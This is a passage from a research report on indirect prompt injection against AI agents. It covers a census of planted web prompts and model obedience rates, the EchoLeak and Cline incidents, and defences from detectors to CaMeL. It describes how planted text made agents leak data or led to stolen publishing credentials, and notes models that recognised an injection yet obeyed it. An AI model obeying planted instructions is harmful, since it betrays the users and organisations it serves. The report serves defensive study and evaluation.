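These prompts tend to stay up. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. Visitors rarely see them because 87% of the injections in the census were invisible on the displayed page.

### How often models obeyed

To test whether such prompts work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs. The researchers read every answer and recorded whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of writing the summary.

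| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models had the highest rate of following planted instructions, 8.0%, when reading pages as plain text. Larger models followed 2.4–3.4% of the instructions in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think that a page's structure helps models resist because it shows that someone hid the text. Converting the page to plain text removes that structure, so the planted sentence looks like part of the article.

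The errors arose because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model, so the failed runs don't show that it resisted the attack. But the errors explain little of the gap, since excluding the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. This adjustment could still be too small, because the small models were the most likely to obey and also had the most trouble with long pages. The snapshots are better evidence for the value of structure, since few of those runs failed.

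The rates may also be low because some models never received the planted instruction. Converting a page to plain text normally discards its headers and comments, and a snapshot of the displayed page may leave out hidden text. If the instruction was lost this way, the test understates how often these models follow the planted instructions they do receive.

The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injected text in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

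These compliance rates come from summaries, so they don't measure what an agent with access to a browser or a bank account would do. They also leave out attacks that disrupt the task without being obeyed. For example, a model could ignore a request for random numbers but spend half its summary warning the reader about it, and this test would count the attack as failed.

### What the counts can't show

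The census sorts prompts by purpose, and its categories don't match the two tests used for single runs, so the apparent preference for disruption over hijacking on the web could be misleading. A prompt that demands random numbers specifies the exact output, so a run in which the model obeys counts as both a hijack and a disruption, as with the attack designed to freeze robot arms. Of the 8,894 disruptive prompts, 8,885 are meant to replace the model's task with another one, so almost none are untargeted, meaning that any failure would satisfy the attacker.

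The safer conclusion is that most people who plant these prompts only want the agent to stop being useful. This fits the fact that many of them are site owners.

The search method is also better at finding crude attacks, because it looks for well-known phrases, mainly in English, that a thief who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to avoid. The false safety notices that misled the kitchen robots, for example, worked by giving a plausible reason and didn't need to mention earlier instructions. The census also leaves out text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show planted text only to AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues present their total as a lower bound. The count of 13 attempts at data theft is probably much less complete than the count of 8,469 requests for junk, since pranksters and angry site owners have little reason to be subtle.

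Irrelevant output was also the most common aim in the attacks that Unit 42 detected, at 28.6%, but data destruction came second, at 14.2%. In the census, attempts to run commands of any kind made up only 1%. Unit 42 used its company's own security monitoring, which may pick up more malicious sites than a general archive does.

The injections Google found were mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI visitors, with few attempts at theft and little sophistication. Google thought the file-deleting prompts were unlikely to work. But its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

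### Common attacks and harmful ones

If an agent meets an injection on one page in 124,000 and follows 3.9% of them, as the rates above suggest, it will obey roughly one in every 3.2 million pages it reads. An assistant that reads 1,000 pages a day would take almost nine years to obey one, and a company that scrapes a billion pages would collect about 300 results altered by an injection. This estimate assumes that the agent reads pages at random from Common Crawl and that the 100 tested prompts are typical. Injections are less common on the most popular sites, so many assistants would meet them even less often.

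The damage from obeying an injected instruction depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. A spoiled summary usually does little harm, and 300 of them in a billion would hardly matter. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says, "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk." Forcepoint's ten examples included attempts to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal access keys.

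Unit 42 ranks attacks by the harm they are meant to do, and disruption appears at both ends of its scale. It rates attempts to produce irrelevant output as low severity, attempts to make an agent spend money as high, and attempts to delete a database or crash the host computer as critical. Unit 42 says it rates intent because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed.

Some of the attempts are clearly criminal. Unit 42 found pages with instructions meant to make agents buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Finding such instructions on a page doesn't show that an agent paid.

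A scam advert that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use. Shoppers could lose money to the scam even if the injection had failed.

### EchoLeak: a serious flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's private files and messages. The security research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public in June, after the fix.

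An attacker would have used the flaw to steal private data. In the general pattern Willison (2025) describes, planted text makes the assistant look up private information and add it to a web address that leads to the attacker's server. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot could leak the data without the user doing anything. Copilot could still complete the user's task while leaking data, so the user might notice nothing.

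Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it without customers having to act. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact "total" and exploitation "none". CISA made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, and a quiet leak could be hard to find even later.

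EchoLeak wouldn't appear in a census of public web pages, because the information at risk was inside companies' own systems. It would also add almost nothing to a count of attacks, even though a successful attack could have exposed a company's confidential documents.

### Cline: from a bug report to thousands of computers

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, reached the public. The project used an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against that agent as a step towards stealing the credentials needed to publish Cline's software.

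Willison (2026) describes an agent that had the seemingly harmless job of sorting bug reports. The automated process that ran the agent shared a store of saved files with the process that published new versions. Someone who took control of the agent could tamper with those files, wait for the publishing process to load them, and steal that process's credentials. A security researcher had already reported the flaw, and Willison criticises Cline for not dealing with it promptly. The harm did not depend on whether the agent also sorted the bug report correctly.

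At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The official advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), states that the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated and non-malicious program, on the user's computer. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and withdrew the unauthorised one at 11:30, according to OSV's copy of the advisory.

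The Hacker News (2026) reports that people and automated systems downloaded the package about 4,000 times in those eight hours. The tool normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 every eight hours, so the bad version seems to have spread through ordinary updates and installations. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Not every download means an affected person, because automated systems can download the same package many times.

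Some users therefore got software they hadn't asked for, but Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed. The outcome could have been far worse, because the attacker could make users' computers run an installation command. We don't know why the attacker chose one that installed a harmless program.

The advisory confirms the stolen credentials and the altered package, but the evidence that prompt injection played a part comes from the incident database and outside analysis. If that account is right, one hijacked agent affected other people more than any of the thousands of junk prompts in the census is known to have done.

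### Deliberate derailment leaves little trace

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately disrupted a deployed agent. There is plenty of evidence of attempts, including the endless page that Google found and the page in Unit 42's report that tries to crash the agent's computer. Neither team reports that the page it found disrupted an agent. Official lists of software flaws include some that could disable agents, such as the 15 that AgentDoS uncovered, but researchers found these by testing software, not by observing attacks on working systems.

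This could mean that derailment rarely works or rarely matters, but derailment would also be easy to miss. A hijacked agent that publishes unauthorised software leaves the package as evidence, and other companies investigate it. If an agent instead returns nonsense or stops halfway, the user is likely to blame the model and try again. A company whose scraper collects junk from a protected site has little reason to announce it, and the site's owner may never find out that the prompt worked.

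## Whether a defence against one attack stops the other

An agent can ignore every planted instruction and still fail to complete the user's task. Nearly all defences for software agents were designed to prevent hijacking, and their effect on disruption varies widely. Some help the agent finish the task, but the strictest can cause more tasks to fail than the attack does.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, set three requirements for a defence. The agent must not complete the attacker's task (measured by attack success rate). It must still complete the user's task while under attack (utility under attack). When there is no attack, it must complete about as many tasks as it did without the defence (benign utility). A defence that detects an injection but then drops the user's task fails the second requirement.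 Refusing the task makes sense when the user is the attacker, but here the user has done nothing wrong.

The containment argument from the start of this report shows that a defence against plan disruption also limits goal hijacking if the attacker's goal is incompatible with the user's task. Every such hijack is also a failure of the user's task, so a defence that lets the agent complete 95% of attacked tasks, whatever the attacker tries, can allow such hijacks in at most 5% of them. The reverse isn't guaranteed, because a defence could block every hijack and still leave the agent unable to complete any task. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that leave the user's task intact, such as secretly copying a report.

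### Detectors that reject text

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores text for signs of injection, and the software rejects text that scores too high. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a DeBERTa detector and several other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The figures below weight the four environments equally.

| Defence | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, attacked | Hijacked |
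|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 60.9% | 34.2% |
| Detector | 40.5% | 32.0% | 14.0% |
| Special characters around tool results | 74.0% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| User's request repeated | 81.5% | 69.9% | 23.7% |
| Filter that rewrites tool results | 67.7% | 68.0% | 0.0% |

The detector more than halved the hijacking rate, but it also roughly halved the completion rate. Most of that drop was unrelated to attacks, since completion fell by 42 percentage points even when there was no attack. On τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks, the detector cut the hijacking rate from 56.1% to zero, but it also cut the completion rate on attacked tasks from 47.4% to 5.7%.

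False alarms matter even more on the open web, where injections are rare. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in the Common Crawl census, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean pages will reject about 1,240 of them for every injected page the agent meets.

### Filters that keep the rest

A filter removes the suspicious part of a text and passes on the rest. *AutoDojo* used the detector PIGuard to score each sentence of a tool's output and delete the flagged ones. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, this reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard hijacking message from under 10% to zero, but it also cut benign utility, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

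*AutoDojo* gives an example based on the task described earlier, in which a planted message replaces the contents of a bill. PIGuard deletes most of the message, which leaves the agent with no bill to pay, so both the hijack and the user's task fail. A second version of the attack presents the attacker's account as an ordinary payment detail. PIGuard detects no instruction to delete, and the agent pays the attacker.

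More selective filters also read the user's request. The last row of the table shows Bhagwatkar and colleagues' "Sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove instructions unrelated to the request. It stopped nearly every hijack and raised completion under attack from 60.9% to 68.0%, so it helped against both attacks. But completion fell by about 15 points when there was no attack.

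Whether the filter increases the total number of completed tasks depends on a, the share of tasks that attackers reach:

tasks completed = (1 − a) × benign utility + a × utility under attack

With the table's figures, the Sanitizer improves overall utility only if attackers reach more than about 68% of tasks. Another table in the same paper gives it a benign utility of 74.1%, which lowers the threshold to about 56%. Few agents face attacks that often, so the main reason to install this filter is to prevent hijacks. The filter may also reduce benign utility less than these figures suggest. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which it seemed to do so, and found that it had removed necessary information in only two. In the other seven, the agent failed because of its own mistakes.

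Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model for the same job. (This is a different Wang from those in earlier sections.) A filter that deleted every command would also remove legitimate instructions, such as the items in an email titled "TODOs for the week", and they wanted DataFilter to keep these. In their tests, it cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while lowering utility by about one point.

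Attackers succeed much more often when they adapt to a filter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried three increasingly strong kinds of attack in AgentDojo's Slack environment. In the strongest, a language model revised the injections using feedback from the defence. Together, the three kinds of attack succeeded 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor and 30.0% against the Sanitizer. The agent completed 57.5% of the users' tasks with either filter, even though PromptArmor allowed far more hijacks.

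### Why some checks miss disruption

Some defences look for the effects of an injection instead of its wording. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses two such checks. One asks the model what data it expects from a tool and in what format, then passes on only that data. An agent that needs an email address doesn't receive the comments field, where an attacker may have hidden an instruction. This also removes many distractions, but an attacker's email address would still get through because it has the right format.

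The second check handles longer texts, such as an email that the user wants summarised. It gives the text to a language model and tests whether the model tries to use a tool. If the model does, the software can reject the text with an error or remove the part that prompted the attempt. Otherwise, the software treats the text as safe. A planted instruction to stop work or write nonsense requires no tool, so this check would probably let it through.

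With both checks, the average hijacking rate was below 1%, and the completion rate was moderate. Yu and colleagues combine the two rates into a single measure of risk:

risk = attack success rate ÷ utility under attack

This measure can favour a nearly useless agent. If a defence lets 1% of hijacks succeed and the agent completes 80% of its tasks, the risk is 1.25%. If the defence stops every hijack but the agent completes only 5% of its tasks, the risk is zero.

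### Reminding the model of its task

Repeating the user's request after each tool result is much simpler than filtering, and it helped against both attacks in the GPT-4o test. The hijacking rate fell from 34.2% to 23.7%, and completion under attack rose from 60.9% to 69.9%. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed the benchmark's impossible tasks and overly strict checks, repeating the request still raised completion, from 72.2% to 79.9%.

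Completion under attack rose from 50.2% to 76.5% in Workspace but stayed at about 65% in Slack. Workspace accounted for nearly three-quarters of the average gain. Completion in Workspace also rose by nine points without an attack, so the reminder probably helped the model keep track of long tasks in general.

If a reminder only brings the agent back to the user's task after a hijack, it prevents disruption but not hijacking, and it may make the hijack harder to notice.

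### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't do it. The training may not work against unfamiliar attacks, and it can make the model less useful. Peng and colleagues' training cut hijacks in Slack by 43 points but also cut completion under attack by 22 points.

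He and colleagues tested seven defences, including prompting, filtering and training, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each defence and against the model with no defence. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to the defence. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

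The training method RETA teaches the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, which stays the same however often an attacker rewords an injection. Training rewards the model for rejecting the attacker's task and completing the user's. RETA kept the average success rate of six adaptive attacks at 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another, while preserving most of the models' utility.

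This is a promising way to defend against both attacks, because the training penalises an agent that stays safe by doing nothing. However, the attackers in these tests were trying to hijack the agent, and an attacker who tried to make it fail might find different weaknesses.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The defences above all let the model choose its next action after reading untrusted text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the main model instead writes the whole plan first, and ordinary software enforces it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the user wants the quarterly report sent to her supervisor, whose address is in some meeting notes.

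1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the report, opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the report to it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model never reads the notes.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return information.
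4. The interpreter stores the address with labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Values calculated from the address inherit its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written as ordinary code. If the call would break the policy, CaMeL can block it or ask the user to confirm.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to email the report to an outsider as well. The instruction can't add a second email, because the program sends only one, but the attacker could make the quarantined model return the outsider's address instead of the supervisor's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a worked example of both effects. The injection can't change the message's subject or body, but the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and keeps its untrusted label, so a suitable policy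 can stop the email.

In that case, neither the outsider nor the supervisor gets anything. CaMeL has turned a hijack into a disruption, which is usually better for the user, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the report has succeeded.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that designs of this kind guarantee that text from the environment can't add an unplanned tool call, as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps run. This guarantee limits which actions the agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that those actions achieve what the user wanted. For example, if the notes contain no address, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still fail.

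### What CaMeL leaves open

Even against hijacking, the protection is incomplete, because an attacker can still change the data passed to a planned action unless suitable policies prevent it. According to Wang and colleagues, current designs of this kind also fail to stop some attacks that affect neither the sequence of actions nor the flow of data. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an invoice, a planted instruction could make the quarantined model report a total of $50 instead of $500 without any forbidden tool call.

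Private information can also leak indirectly. If a program requests a web page only when a private value is above some limit, anyone who sees the request learns something about the value. *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that the CaMeL paper examined this kind of leak, as well as leaks through errors that change later actions and through timing. CaMeL's strict mode addresses the paper's examples of the first two, and its interpreter provides no clock for the timing attack to use.

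*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses two further gaps in CaMeL, both raised in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The interpreter can leave a "trusted" label on a value that depends on an untrusted condition, particularly when the program skips a step because of that condition. CaMeL also retries after some failures, and a pattern of failures that depends on the policy can reveal private information.

Memory creates another gap. Chang and colleagues, who classified prompt injections, point out that an agent may save a planted rule and later read it back as trusted guidance. Limits on untrusted text don't help once the rule is no longer labelled untrusted.

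### What the strict designs cost

*AutoDojo* compared CaMeL with other defences in three AgentDojo environments, and the table gives its results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The "reminder" is a sentence before each tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in that result. Progent uses a language model to work out which tool calls the user's request justifies, and blocks the rest. The generated attacks adapt to the defence.

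| Defence | Task completed, no attack | Hijacked, standard message | Task completed, standard message | Hijacked, generated attack | Task completed, generated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 77.4% | 16.5% | 77.9% |
| Reminder | 89.5% | 4.9% | 81.0% | 5.9% | 83.0% |
| PIGuard | 45.6% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 10.5% | 52.7% |
| DataFilter | 91.2% | 2.3% | 81.5% | 14.7% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 73.8% | 4.6% | 73.3% |
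| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 0.5% | 44.2% |

(The first column covers 57 tasks and the others 389 pairs of tasks and attacker's goals. Tasks with more attacker's goals count more heavily in the pairs, which may be why CaMeL seems to do better under attack.)

CaMeL stopped almost every hijack, but the agent using it completed only 38.6% of tasks even when there was no attacker. Attacks had little further effect on that rate. The undefended agent completed twice as many tasks under attack, so using no defence would be better if only finishing tasks mattered.

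Some of this loss comes from planning in advance. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the plan can't include the items because the privileged model hasn't seen the list. But only 4 of the 57 tasks were this open-ended, so they can't explain most of the loss. In another 36, the agent had to read details such as an amount or a recipient from outside material. Policies on untrusted values may have blocked some of these, and the model may have written faulty programs for others, but *AutoDojo* doesn't separate the causes.

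In other tests, CaMeL also reduces hijacks but leaves many of the user's tasks unfinished. In Chang and colleagues' 40 generated cases, it cut hijacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, while the agent completed only 27.5% of the user's tasks. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, *AutoDojo* cites earlier tests in which CaMeL prevented every hijack for every model, but no agent completed a task. CaMeL needs policies written for each environment, which makes it hard to use in unfamiliar ones.

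The reminder worked surprisingly well on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, reducing hijacks and raising completion under both attacks without impairing ordinary work. It was much weaker on GPT-4o-mini, where generated attacks still succeeded 40.4% of the time. DataFilter worked well against the standard message but barely reduced hijacks from generated attacks.

*AutoDojo* generates attacks to hijack the agent, so the completion rates don't show what would happen if someone set out to disrupt the agent. CaMeL's low hijacking rate is strong evidence that it resists hijacking, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. CaMeL offers no similar guarantee that the agent will complete its task.

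### When the necessary data is gone

Even a perfect defence against planted instructions can't recover information that the attacker has destroyed. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from those in earlier sections) makes this limit explicit. It generates several answers to the same request, each with different guidance on how to reason, and picks the one that best fits the user's task. In effect, it looks for at least one answer that the injection did not corrupt.

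This works only if the contaminated material still contains enough of the original data. They write that if the attacker has removed that data entirely, "no defense can be expected to preserve utility of the target task". In their test of such an attack, SecInfer still greatly reduced the hijacking rate but couldn't preserve the user's task.

No defence can recover information that an attacker has removed if it has only the damaged material to work with. Suppose an attacker replaces a bill with a blank page. An agent that sees only that page can't know how much to pay, however well it reasons. It can avoid paying the attacker and report that the bill is missing, but it can't finish the task without another source.

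A hijacker often has a reason to leave the data alone, because a completed task attracts less attention, but a disruptor does not. Deleting a file or overwriting a bill requires no prompt injection, so defences against planted instructions don't protect against this.

### Blocking or allowing when a check fails

A defence that checks text or actions also needs a rule for when the check gives no usable answer, for example because the checking model is overloaded or returns something unreadable. The software can then either block the action (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

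Let q be the chance that the action is the attacker's, given that the check has failed. Let H be the loss if the attacker's action goes ahead, and D the loss if the software blocks a legitimate one. On average:

cost of allowing = q × H

cost of blocking = (1 − q) × D

Blocking an action costs less on average than allowing it when q > D ÷ (D + H), where q is the probability that the action is the attacker's, D is the cost of blocking a legitimate action, and H is the cost of allowing an attacker's action. If a delayed payment costs the user $5 and a stolen one costs $5,000, the software should block a payment whenever there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is the attacker's. If a missing summary and a spoiled one each cost $1, the software should block the summary only when an attack is more likely than not.

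But q depends on what the software does when the check times out. If it allows the action, a hijacker has a reason to cause timeouts, so a timeout is a sign of attack. If it blocks the action, a hijacker gains nothing from a timeout, but a disruptor can stop the agent by overloading the check.

Blocking can stop legitimate tasks even when there is no attacker. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of actions and a task needs ten checked actions, the chance that all ten go through is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the check would needlessly stop nearly one task in five.

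A single rule for all actions is therefore a poor choice. It makes sense to block payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which can be hard to reverse, and to allow reading a page or drafting a reply. But an unchecked page could still influence a later payment, so the software should label the page as unchecked and require a working check before anything from it affects a payment. CaMeL's labels could support such a rule.

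The agent could also ask the user, which works well for an occasional payment but has the drawbacks described earlier for spending limits. For a robot, even stopping may be dangerous, so "block" has to mean moving to a safe state, not just cutting the power.

### Measures that help against both attacks

The measures that work against both attacks mostly protect the system around the model.

Source authentication can protect against both attacks, because outsiders who can't alter a company's bills or insert messages into its records can't use them to hijack or disrupt the agent. But authentication proves only where a message came from, not that it can be trusted. A supplier can send a fraudulent bill from its own account, and an attacker may take over a colleague's mailbox. Authentication also does little to protect an agent that has to read the public web, where the owner of a page may be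 the attacker.

Redundant data, such as a second copy of the bill, gets around SecInfer's limit because the agent no longer depends on the damaged copy. It also helps against hijacking. If the payment details on a bill differ from those on file, the agent can hold the payment, which could have stopped the attack that got past PIGuard. The copies need to be independent, since an attacker who can edit the original may also be able to edit a backup in the same folder.

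**Retries.** A second attempt can rescue a task that failed, but it also gives a hijacker another chance. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of completing the task, a 2% chance of being hijacked and a 48% chance of failing visibly, with no overlap. If the software retries only visible failures and allows three attempts, both of the first two chances rise by the same factor:

1 + 0.48 + 0.48² ≈ 1.71

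If the attempts are independent, completion rises to about 86% and hijacking to 3.4%. But an agent that reads the same damaged file each time will probably fail each time, so a retry should use a different source where possible. Limits on steps and spending are also needed to prevent endless retries.

**Limits on authority.** An agent that can read files but not delete them can't destroy them, whether the attacker wants to steal something or just cause trouble. Such limits reduce the harm from both attacks, but they don't ensure that the task gets done, and limits that are too tight make tasks fail. Progent, which sets such limits, lowered benign utility by at most about 11 points in the AgentDojo tests, but on AgentDyn it cut GPT-4o-mini's from 46.7% to 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%.

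**Safe fallback states.** When an agent can't continue safely, it should save its progress and report what went wrong. For example, an agent that can't verify a supplier's account number could save the payment as a draft and point out the discrepancy. The attacker doesn't get paid, and the user can call the supplier to confirm the number before sending the payment.
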